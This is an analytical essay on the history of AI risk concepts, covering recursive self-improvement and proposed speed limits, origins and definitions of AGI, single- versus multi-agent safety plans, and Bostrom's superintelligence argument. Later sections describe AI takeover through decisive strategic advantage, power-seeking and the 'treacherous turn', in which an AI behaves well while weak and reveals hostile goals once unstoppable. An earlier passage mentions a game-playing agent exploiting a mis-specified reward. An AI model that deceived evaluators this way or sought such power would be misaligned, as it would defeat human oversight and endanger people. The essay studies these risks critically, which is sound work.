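Fisher and Severini argue that the singularity movement fell out of fashion, but that people who dropped its language kept its assumptions. The research group Forethought is a good example. Its 2025 paper *Three types of intelligence explosion* divided Good's idea by the feedback loops involved. In a software intelligence explosion, AI makes progress accelerate just by improving the programs and training methods behind AI. In an AI-technology explosion, AI must also design better chips. In a full-stack explosion, it must also improve the factories that make them. The software explosion will probably come first, because training a new model takes much less time than building a factory.

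The distinction matters for policy because outsiders would have more time to notice a full-stack explosion than a software explosion. A software explosion could happen inside one company with the chips it already owns, much as Yudkowsky pictured in 2008. A full-stack explosion would involve supply chains, construction and many firms, which is closer to Hanson's view.

The expectation of very fast progress now supports a wider range of research than it did at the Singularity Institute. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence, new weapons such as drone swarms, the rights of digital beings, the ownership of resources in space, and the use of AI to improve public reasoning. Expecting fast progress evidently doesn't force researchers to concentrate on one machine's goals. That focus also depended on assuming that a single system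 would pull ahead of the rest.

AI companies have adopted a different phrase, "recursive self-improvement", for the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that AI-driven research and recursive self-improvement formed one of the four areas on the research agenda of the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI company Anthropic. The others were jobs and the economy, threats such as cyberattacks, and the behaviour of AI agents in the world.

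According to Scientific American, Anthropic said in June that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its systems, up from low single digits before early 2025, and that its engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier. The company added that it was "not there yet". Code is an input to research, so an eightfold increase in code doesn't imply an equal increase in progress, especially if Thorstad is right about diminishing returns. But AI was by then routinely helping to build AI, as in the feedback loop that Good imagined.

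Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has known this debate since at least 2011, when he was on the first phone call between Karnofsky and Tallinn about the Singularity Institute's work. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit "to prevent full recursive self-improvement".

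Amodei writes that recursive self-improvement is a broad spectrum, though people often treat it as something that is either happening or not. At one end, AI companies have for years used models for dull jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a model would build its successor without any human intervention or understanding, and that successor would build the next. He thinks that AI can't yet do this but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to let it. He proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Meanwhile, Anthropic would wait 14 days as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company might lengthen the delay over time.

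The growth equations give some idea of what such a rule could achieve. Hyperbolic growth requires the interval between generations to shrink towards zero. A fixed wait sets a minimum interval, so if each generation improves on the last by no more than some fixed factor, growth can be at most exponential. The length of the wait still matters a great deal. If nothing else slowed the work, a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year, and if each doubled the ability of the last, ability would increase about 67 million times over the year. A 90-day wait would allow four generations and a sixteenfold increase. Training a model also takes time, so the real figures would be lower. However, the rule covers only the newest model, and older ones could continue the research.

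In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström made a similar calculation and was appalled. He supposes that six more generations would take AI beyond human control. With a 14-day wait for each generation, the pledge would delay that point by only 84 days. He wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its competitors do. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He wants a law to impose the longer wait on every company at the frontier.

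## Artificial general intelligence and the idea of one general system

The growth equations in the singularity debate represent a machine's ability as a single number, x. People who talk about "artificial general intelligence" easily treat ability the same way, because the phrase sounds like one quantity that a single machine either has or lacks. The physicist who first used the phrase, as far as anyone has found, had something quite different in mind.

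### Two coinages

Gubrud prepared *Nanotechnology and International Security* for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology in 1997. His main fear was an arms race between countries whose factories could copy themselves. If the number of factories doubled with every generation, a country that started one generation late would face roughly twice as many weapons as it had. No country could safely wait, and whichever got ahead would be tempted to strike.

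Artificial intelligence was part of the argument because it could cause much the same trouble even without nanotechnology. People had always limited how fast a state could arm, since they get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. In keeping with this worry, *Nanotechnology and International Security* defined artificial general intelligence as systems at least as complex and fast as the human brain, with a command of general knowledge, that could replace a human mind in almost any "industrial or military operations". They had to be capable of tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, but did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

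Gubrud wrote about these systems in the plural. Their owners could copy them without putting each copy through twenty years of schooling, and could network "armies" of them to work on large problems. He thought AI would probably evolve through varied and unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence. He proposed arms control, a treaty against weapons in orbit and, eventually, a shared system of international security. So the first problems anyone attached to the phrase concerned relations between states, and hardly involved the goals of a single machine.

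The phrase spread from a second source. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about approaches to powerful AI with broad abilities, provisionally titled "Real AI". He knew that title was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but soon decided it was better than the alternatives. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

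*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001 instead. It also quotes Gubrud's definition without the words "industrial or military". The omission may well be a slip, but it changes the definition from a description of something that could run an arms race to one of an all-purpose worker.

Goertzel had two objections to the main rival term, "strong AI", which Kurzweil was using. First, its opposite is "weak AI", which seemed needlessly insulting to people who had built existing systems such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Second, the philosopher John Searle had already given "strong AI" another meaning, which Goertzel summarises as the view that we should credit a system with a mind if it behaves as if it had one.

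He also had doubts about all three words of the replacement term. "Artificial" suggests a tool, and he didn't think of AGI as only a tool. He questioned "general" because "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general", and "intelligence" because nobody has a very clear idea of what it is. In 2010 he presented a formal definition that separated how general an intelligence is from how much of it there is. He calls terminology boring but says it makes more difference in practice than it should.

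He liked the phrase because it contained the familiar "AI" and recalled the *g factor* from psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise what the tests have in common in a single number, g. The association suited a book title, but it also encourages readers to picture machine intelligence as a position on one scale, where the human level is the point that matters. Later writers also began to refer to "an AGI", which suggests a single thing that somebody builds and that arrives on a particular date. Of these ideas, Gubrud's definition contained only the comparison with humans.

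### One line for every agent

Legg later gave the single scale a mathematical form. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed experts' informal definitions of intelligence into one idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They took their framework from *reinforcement learning*, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. An agent acts, its environment sends back observations and a reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Almost any test fits this form. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right.

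Their measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum runs over all environments that a computer could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

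The weighting favors simple environments so that an agent will do well on average if it follows Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

Υ is a single real number, so it can rank a chess computer, a dog and a company against each other. Legg and Hutter count this as an advantage because it permits "direct comparisons between different agents on a single scale". Deep Blue scores very low because it earns almost no reward outside chess, and chess has a small weight. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards scores higher. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, scores highest. Nobody can build AIXI or compute Υ exactly, because no program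 can calculate K in general.

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence has no human threshold. They wondered whether people would score much higher on it than some learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

A toy example shows what a single number can leave out. Suppose that only four environments exist, with complexities of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. System A earns half the available reward in every environment. System B earns all of it in the simplest environment and none in the others. The last column shows the two systems combined, with a dispatcher that picks the better system for each environment.

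| Environment | Weight | System A | System B | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Third | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fourth | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weighted total | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A and B are equally intelligent by this measure, but anyone responsible for their safety would also want to know that A is unreliable at everything, while B fails completely but predictably at three tasks out of four.

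The tie also depends on the weights. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, which this theory represents by a *reference machine*. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, and that this number is small for reasonable machines. But the weights are powers of two, so a ten-bit shift can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) describes the choice of machine as "highly nontrivial". In the toy case, if the first two environments swap complexities, A stays at 0.5 and B drops to 0.25.

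The pair scores higher than either of its members. This is consistent with the theory, which puts no limits on what goes on inside an agent, so a group of programs counts as one agent as long as it has one stream of actions and one stream of rewards. But nobody could tell from the score which member did what, or whether some members were working against others.

### Safety for one agent

In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) survey the research that developed around this idea. They adopt Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence because it "measures what matters for control".

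One argument for AI risk starts from the claim that a more intelligent agent has more control over the parts of the world that affect its goals. If two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the more intelligent one will typically succeed. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so machines won't acquire good goals just by becoming more intelligent. An AGI whose goals differ from ours would therefore probably achieve them at our expense at some point.

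Anyone who accepts this will want to give the machine the right goals, make sure it keeps them when it modifies itself, and be able to correct it or switch it off if something goes wrong. Everitt and colleagues found these problems, which they call value specification, reliability and corrigibility, in several research agendas. An early example of a value specification problem was a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. Its designers had rewarded slightly the wrong thing, so it went in circles and crashed into obstacles instead of winning the race.

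All three problems concern one agent and the people in charge of it. The review lists multi-agent systems among the problems that had received less attention. According to the review, running many copies of an AI in parallel undermines the idea of a single agent interacting with the world. Of the agendas it compares, only the one from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, was broad enough to cover the legal, economic, political and military consequences of AGI, which had been most of Gubrud's subject.

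The review also includes a dissenting view from Drexler, the engineer who regretted the term "gray goo". He said in a 2017 personal communication that an AGI need not be an agent with goals. AI tools could take over more and more of AI research until the whole process was superhuman, even though nothing in it made long-term plans. Bostrom and the essayist Gwern Branwen had both worried that this wouldn't last, because tools become more useful as people let them do more, and competing developers would find it hard to resist turning them into agents. A collection of specialised tools might also start to behave like an agent even though none of its parts did.

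Seven years later, many of the same ideas appeared in the plans of a company that was trying to build AGI. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how Google DeepMind meant to avoid severe harm from an AI that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They thought such systems could plausibly exist by 2030. They sorted the dangers into four areas:

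- misuse, in which a user deliberately gets the AI to do harm
- misalignment, in which the AI knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend
- mistakes, in which the AI does harm without knowing it
- structural risks, which arise among many people, organisations or AI systems, and which nobody could have prevented by fixing just one of them

The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It proposes to address misalignment by training the model under close supervision, with AI helping the human supervisors, and then treating the finished model as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary precautions such as testing to deal with most mistakes. They leave structural risks out of scope because each would need its own solution and many require new norms and institutions that a developer can't supply.

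That is a reasonable division of labour for a company's technical staff. But the argument concerns what a developer can do, and someone could accept it and still believe that the structural risks are larger. The plan assumes that abilities will not leap far ahead of the computing power and effort that go into them, even if progress becomes very fast in calendar time. Researchers could then test their methods on each generation of models before the next. The plan does not depend on a sudden break of the kind that people associated with the singularity.

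### Safety for many systems

In December 2025, eight months after that plan appeared, another group at Google DeepMind questioned its starting point. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) object that most safety research assumes a "monolithic" AGI. They think general ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of them general, which they call *patchwork AGI*. Sébastien Krier worked on both this paper and the earlier plan.

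The paper's example is a group of agents that produces a financial report. One agent, like the dispatcher in the toy case, takes the request and asks a second to search for market news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and income figures, a fourth writes and runs code to find trends, and the first combines the results. The group can analyse a company's finances, although no member could do so alone.

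The case for expecting this is economic. A frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often buy a cheaper one that is good enough, and a market develops for specialist models and for software that routes work among them. In this view AGI is a "state of affairs", much as an economy is. The reasoning is plausible, but it depends on a prediction about prices, and a cheap enough general model would weaken it. Tomašev and colleagues reply that a specialist model might still cost slightly less.

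A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but a patchwork AGI may have no developer and no clear moment of arrival. It could emerge gradually as agents with new skills join the network, or quickly if somebody introduces a better program for dividing up the work. To detect it, researchers would have to look for groups of agents that routinely solve problems beyond any one member's ability, and for clusters of agents that keep exchanging a lot of information. Agents that are harmless individually might collude or fail to coordinate, and it might be impossible to determine who was responsible.

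The proposed remedies look more like financial regulation than machine learning. Agents would trade in markets separated from the open internet and the real financial system. They would carry reputations, auditors could inspect their transactions, and people would have to approve some actions before they affected anything outside these markets. This develops the idea of a "sandbox economy" from *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which classifies such economies by whether they were designed or emerged on their own, and by how easily trouble in them can spread to the human economy. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) also takes up the patchwork hypothesis, and warns that checking every agent separately does not show that the whole system is safe.

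Both sides use terms that make the boundary between one system and many seem sharper than it is. A thousand agents may all be copies of one model and so share its faults, in which case aligning that model is most of the work of aligning them. Tomašev and colleagues want protection for individual agents as well as for the network. They also concede that including people in the network arguably makes the idea of patchwork AGI trivial, since a company full of clever employees with AI tools can already do almost anything. They would count a mixed group as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, only if the agents set the objectives and the people did narrow jobs for them.

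### The word or the theory?

The paper by Tomašev and colleagues is good evidence that researchers took "AGI" to mean one system, but the order of events suggests that the term didn't cause them to do so. I. J. Good wrote about "the first ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, and Yudkowsky was planning his seed AI by 2000, before Legg suggested the term to Goertzel as a title. Reinforcement learning, which has one agent and one stream of reward, is also older than the term, and engineers had long used the same arrangement in control theory. In this framework, everything outside the agent is part of the environment, including other agents. Researchers who start from this framework will tend to ask about the agent's goal, because the theory has a symbol for it.

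Research agendas can overlap even if only some of them talk about AGI. Everitt and colleagues write that the connection to AGI "has all but vanished" in the 2017 agenda by Ion Stoica and colleagues at Berkeley. Yet that agenda shares several problems with those that talk about AGI, such as protecting a system from hostile inputs and making its decisions understandable. Researchers have also used the term AGI when writing about many systems. Gubrud used it for armies of machines, and Tomašev and colleagues kept it in the title of a paper about networks of systems. The term evidently doesn't prevent people from studying many systems, though others who did so preferred new terms, as in Drexler's "AI services" and the 2020 research agenda ARCHES.

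Companies also have a commercial reason to concentrate on one model. Most of the methods that Tomašev and colleagues list as designed for a single AI also improve a product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones people preferred. A firm that sells a chatbot needs to do something like this whether or not it believes in AGI.

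The theory and the position of the developers probably explain most of the single-agent focus. Both are hard to separate completely from the term AGI, because the same small group developed the name, the mathematics and the research agenda together. Legg proposed the name and, with Hutter, the measure. Hutter and Tom Everitt wrote the 2018 review with Gary Lea, and Everitt and Legg both worked on DeepMind's 2025 plan. The term itself seems, at most, to have made the assumption of a single system easier to overlook. A title like "safety of reinforcement-learning agents" would have made that assumption explicit.

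### Where to draw the line

A usable definition of AGI has to settle which tasks count, how well a system must do them and whom to compare it with. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a framework that rates performance and generality separately. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's summary (*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, 2025), a "Competent" AGI reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Systems of about 2024 count as "Emerging AGI", a level below these.

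Kasirzadeh and Gabriel noticed that the ladder has many levels of performance but only two of generality, "narrow" and "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they suggested five degrees of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. Goertzel had drawn much the same distinction in 2010.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a different comparison, requiring an AGI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of data on human mental tests. Each ability is worth ten points, and a system that scores 100 counts as an AGI.

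| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (out of 100) | 27 | 57 |

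According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an advantage of this approach is that the ten abilities were fixed before anyone tested a machine, so a developer can't claim success by picking the tests its system happens to pass. The paper also criticizes the definition for leaving unclear whether a system need only perform when prompted or must also act on its own initiative.

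*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes the total as an arithmetic mean, which lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. A system with 9 points in each of the ten abilities scores 90, but so does one with 10 points in nine abilities and none in storing new memories, even though it couldn't remember any user it had dealt with before. Reynolds (2025) raises the same problem with speed in *From Checklists to Clusters*. A system that scores 90 per cent on speed gains nine points towards AGI even if it can't retain anything from one session to the next.

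Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the total could mislead and recommend publishing the ten scores beside it. They compare a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest part, yet adding the scores lets strong areas make up for weak ones. If they had multiplied the ten scores and taken the tenth root, both GPT-4 and GPT-5 would have scored zero. That may be too harsh, but it shows how much GPT-5's total of 57 depends on the way the scores are combined.

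For risk research, the paper's score matters less than its list of dangerous kinds of AI that might arrive before or after AGI. The list includes AI that can create a pandemic pathogen and AI that can run a cyber campaign against power grids, neither of which has to be general. If this is right, the date when a system reaches AGI, however AGI is defined, is a poor guide to when the danger starts.

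Burnell and colleagues went further and gave no total score. They divide cognition into a different set of ten faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to an AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then report a profile showing the percentage of people the AI beats in each faculty. They write that even a system in the 99th percentile on all ten would need further study before anyone drew conclusions. When they published in March 2026, good tests did not yet exist for several of the faculties. Legg, who had recommended a single scale in 2007, is the last of the thirteen authors.

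They also decided to test whole systems, including any tools and other AIs these can call on, because companies often don't disclose the parts and the parts may not be separable. This is sensible, but a product could then pass by sending its work to a dozen specialist AIs, and testers would record that patchwork as a single system.

Whether AGI already exists depends on which threshold is used. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that it does in a 2023 essay titled "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here". The Levels framework partly supports their claim, since it classes language models of that time as "Emerging AGI". Two years later, GPT-5 was little more than halfway to AGI on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. In November 2026 Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI", his lowest standard, before 2028 at more than 50 per cent, which implies that it had not yet arrived.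 He specified "minimal" because "AGI" alone no longer refers to a single threshold.

### The "north-star" critique

Some researchers think that better definitions are beside the point. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the field should give up AGI as its guiding aim. Their subject is AI research in general, of which risk research is a small part. They describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

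- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word and assume that they share a goal, when they disagree about what AGI is and why anyone should want it.
- Supercharging bad science: vague goals lead to claims that no experiment could refute. In one case researchers took a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination".
- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers treat the choice of what counts as intelligence as purely technical, although it involves a judgement about which abilities are worth having.
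- Goal lottery: luck or money picks the goal. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and researchers chase top scores on benchmarks that say little about real use.
- Generality debt: developers promise a tool for everything and put off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning.
- Normalized exclusion: a few companies with enough computing power set the goals for a technology that is supposed to serve everyone, without much help from other disciplines or from the people it will affect.

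Claiming that a system is general directly affects safety. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions. As Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres have pointed out, a system that its makers advertise for any environment has no such conditions, so it is hard to say what would count as testing it.

The paper's point about values is also sound. It gives universal intelligence, the idea behind Legg and Hutter's measure, as an example. In the toy case, whoever sets the weights decides whether system B ties with A or scores far lower. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that giving ten points to each ability is one of many possible choices.

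Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to state specific goals, pursue many of them at once and let more kinds of people help choose them. They also consider the objection that AGI could remain a good aim if somebody defined it properly. They grant that the Levels framework avoids some of the traps by bringing disagreements into the open, and that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the rest. The two sets of ten abilities, both published later, are in effect attempts at such a definition. Both papers open with the complaint that AGI is too ambiguous, so the two sides agree on the problem. Burnell and colleagues also ask for independent auditors and hidden test questions, which would deal with much of the bad science.

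Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that however carefully researchers define AGI, the words "intelligence" and "generality" already imply benefits for everyone, and people who want money or power can attach any utopia or catastrophe they like to the term. They also think the field should not have a single vision, although many people like AGI as a goal because it offers one.

This is believable, but the paper doesn't measure the effect. It claims only that talk of AGI makes the traps worse, and several of its best examples have nothing to do with the term. Benchmark-chasing is common throughout machine learning. The AI industry, which did not then call its goal AGI, once bet heavily on expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) while researchers neglected neural networks for decades. Measuring how much the word adds would require comparing laboratories or funders that use it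 with similar ones that don't.

The paper also suggests "supporting and benefiting human beings" as a substitute if the field insists on having one overarching goal. Hardly anyone could object to that goal, but it is much vaguer than any of the AGI definitions the paper criticises.

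## Superintelligence and the idea of a godlike mind

People who define AGI disagree about where the human level lies. The term "superintelligence" avoids most of that dispute because it refers to something so far above the human level that the level's exact position hardly matters. The word is also much older than "AGI", and its earliest known use refers to God.

### From God to film nerds

*Superintelligence* (Nerlich, 2024) traces the word through the quotations in the Oxford English Dictionary. In the first, from 1822, a writer applies "providence" to "the Divine Superintelligence". From 1839 the word could also mean spiritual or paranormal insight, and by about 1876 it could simply mean great intellectual power. Later quotations are irreverent. In 1916 someone mocked the Germans for believing in "their super-intelligence and their Kultur", and a 2007 example is about film nerds whose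 brains make up for their social and physical limitations.

The prefix "super" lost its religious sense in much the same way. According to Oxford University Press's *Super takes off* (2021), a writer in 1599 credited women with "super humane and angelicall natures", but by the time "super-man" became popular in the late nineteenth century, ideas of destiny and evolution had replaced divinity.

The earliest use of "superintelligence" that Nerlich found in English-language news is in a 1977 review of the novel *Michaelmas* by Algis Budrys, in which a newsman secretly runs world events with help from a self-aware program. In 1981 another article predicted a debate about "creating superintelligence". The word stayed rare in books until about 2014, the year Bostrom used it as a title, and then became much more common.

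Nerlich thinks the word *superintelligence* is now regaining its religious sense. Her best example is a 2024 newspaper article that called artificial superintelligence an "inexhaustible, hyper-intelligent super-being", a phrase that apparently came from an IBM blog. A single phrase is weak evidence of a trend. Merriam-Webster's entry for the word has no religious sense. It defines a superintelligence as an entity that surpasses humans overall "or in some particular measure of intelligence", which is broad enough to include a pocket calculator.

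### Bostrom's definitions

Good's term "ultraintelligent machine" covered only machines, and Vinge counted a human mind that merely ran faster as weakly superhuman. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) used his definition from the year before, which required superiority to the best human minds in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. A superintelligence could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Companies and the scientific community did not count, because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person, such as holding a real-time conversation.

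Nick Bostrom's "How Long Before Superintelligence?" is mostly a forecast. Bostrom estimated that the human brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second, and that supercomputers would reach the lower figure by 2008 and the higher one by 2024. He discusses danger only in part of one paragraph near the end, where he calls it contentious whether programmers could guarantee that such machines would never harm people.

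*FAQ* (Bostrom, 1998), a post for transhumanists (people who hope to use technology to overcome human limits), asked how to make sure that superintelligence would benefit people. It also reported that many transhumanists wanted to become superintelligences themselves. People using the same word with nearly the same definition could therefore work on computer forecasts, self-improvement or safety, and the word alone didn't lead even Bostrom, its most famous user, to the problem of control.

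Over the years, the definition also lost wisdom, one of the traditional attributes of God. Bostrom (2009) still counted wisdom as part of intelligence in a short essay titled *Superintelligence*. In *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), intelligence meant something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which a machine might have without any moral insight. In *Superintelligence*, the book that made the word famous, Bostrom (2014) warned against combining every admirable quality into one concept. A society could excel at inventing things and running businesses and still fail to take precautions against its own destruction.

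In the book, Bostrom also dropped the word "singularity" because of its "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". But "superintelligence", the word he kept, had a longer history of religious use.

He divided superintelligence into three forms.

- **Speed:** a system that can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If somebody dropped a teacup, it could watch the cup fall for hours.
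- **Collective:** a large number of smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in 10 billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once.
- **Quality:** a system at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". It would exceed us in the way that we exceed chimpanzees, whose limits are not just a matter of speed.

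A fast mind does best at tasks with many sequential steps, and a collective does best at work its members can divide up. Some problems might require a qualitatively smarter mind. But any of these three kinds of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so Bostrom treats them as equivalent for practical purposes.

MegaEarth is hard to reconcile with the idea of a godlike mind, since everyone on it is an ordinary person. Bostrom also sets the threshold for collective superintelligence relative to the present, and says that by Pleistocene standards, humanity today might already be approaching it. MegaEarth may also be less productive than he supposes. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 5* (2014), part of an online reading group about the book, a reader called PhilGoetz estimated that important advances per scientist fell at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000,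 while the number of scientists rose by about as much. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. Under either account, 700,000 Einsteins would probably make fewer than 700,000 times as many major discoveries as one.

### The argument of the 2014 book

The book's case for concern has several steps, and a reader can accept some of them without the rest.

Bostrom starts with the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He supports it partly with David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, though he argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. He also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at getting what he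 wants. Similarly, a highly intelligent machine could have calculating digits of pi as its only goal.

Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, he explains in a footnote that the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, not which goals engineers are likely to produce. It therefore implies that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee kindness, but it doesn't show that the machine will be hostile.

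The instrumental convergence thesis explains how an odd goal can become dangerous. Whatever its final goal, an agent will usually have reason to stay in existence, keep its present goals, become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources. Even a machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips might never stop working. It could keep using extra resources to check that it had really made 32, as long as it had nothing better to do and checking had no downside.

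This reasoning is sound up to a point, but it has important qualifications. An agent might change its own goals to win the trust of trading partners. It might prefer good advisers to more intelligence of its own. Most importantly, an agent surrounded by rivals of similar strength may find that seizing resources isn't worth the effort. Bostrom's case for unlimited expansion is strongest for an agent with no serious rivals, so it depends on the next step in his argument.

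Whether the leading project gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead large enough to let it take over the world, depends mainly on takeoff speed. Bostrom looked at six Cold War technologies, from the atomic bomb to missiles with several warheads, and found that the second country trailed the first by between one and 60 months. If takeoff lasts hours or days, even a one-month lead is enough to gain that advantage. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

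In between, a modest lead can grow. Suppose an AI needs nine months to get from human level to the *crossover*, the point where its own work becomes the main cause of its improvement, and then three more to become vastly superhuman. A project with a six-month lead will reach that level while its rival is still three months short of the crossover.

Christiano, who expects a slow takeoff, commented on this step in another session of the reading group, Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). He agreed that very fast change would give somebody a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone else. Without such speed, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. A team with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought governments were much more likely to seize a dominant AI company's assets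 than the reverse. His objection concerns how abruptly the balance of power could shift, not AI's goals, and Yudkowsky and Hanson had disagreed about the same question in 2008.

A project with such an advantage could then form a *singleton*, a world order with one effective decision-maker at the top. Bostrom stresses that this could be a democracy or a well-enforced set of global norms as easily as a dominant AI. He compares the situation to the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Bertrand Russell and von Neumann both favoured threatening or launching a first strike to preserve that monopoly. Instead, the United States proposed in 1946 to put nuclear technology under an international agency, and Stalin refused. Human organisations hesitate to use such an advantage because they are divided, unsure of the outcome and reluctant to gamble everything. Bostrom doubts that an AI would have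 all of these inhibitions.

If all this is right, people need a way to control a superintelligence before they build one. Bostrom calls this the *control problem* and divides possible solutions into two kinds. *Capability control* limits what the system can do, for example by isolating it, keeping it weak or installing tripwires that shut it down. *Motivation selection* shapes its goals. Designers might write rules for it, give it limited goals, or have it work out what people would want on reflection, as in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.

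Bostrom argues that testing an AI before release doesn't solve the problem, because of what he calls the *treacherous turn*. An AI with bad goals has a reason to behave well while it is weak, since good behaviour is how it gets released. It would show its real goals only once nobody could stop it. This is a fair point about strategy, but if a dangerous AI would also behave well, no amount of good behaviour can reassure anyone, and researchers need other evidence, such as an understanding of the AI's inner workings.

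### What follows "by definition"

In his 2009 essay, Bostrom writes that superintelligence would be the last invention people ever needed to make "since, by definition, it would be much better at inventing than we are". Good had reached the same conclusion by argument, but Bostrom's definition already includes invention among the fields in which the machine surpasses people, so he needs no further argument that it will be a better inventor.

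Defining superintelligence by its skill is fine, provided that readers notice that skill doesn't include laboratories, money, allies or a winning position. Even a perfect player of noughts and crosses cannot beat a careful child, because the child can always force a draw.

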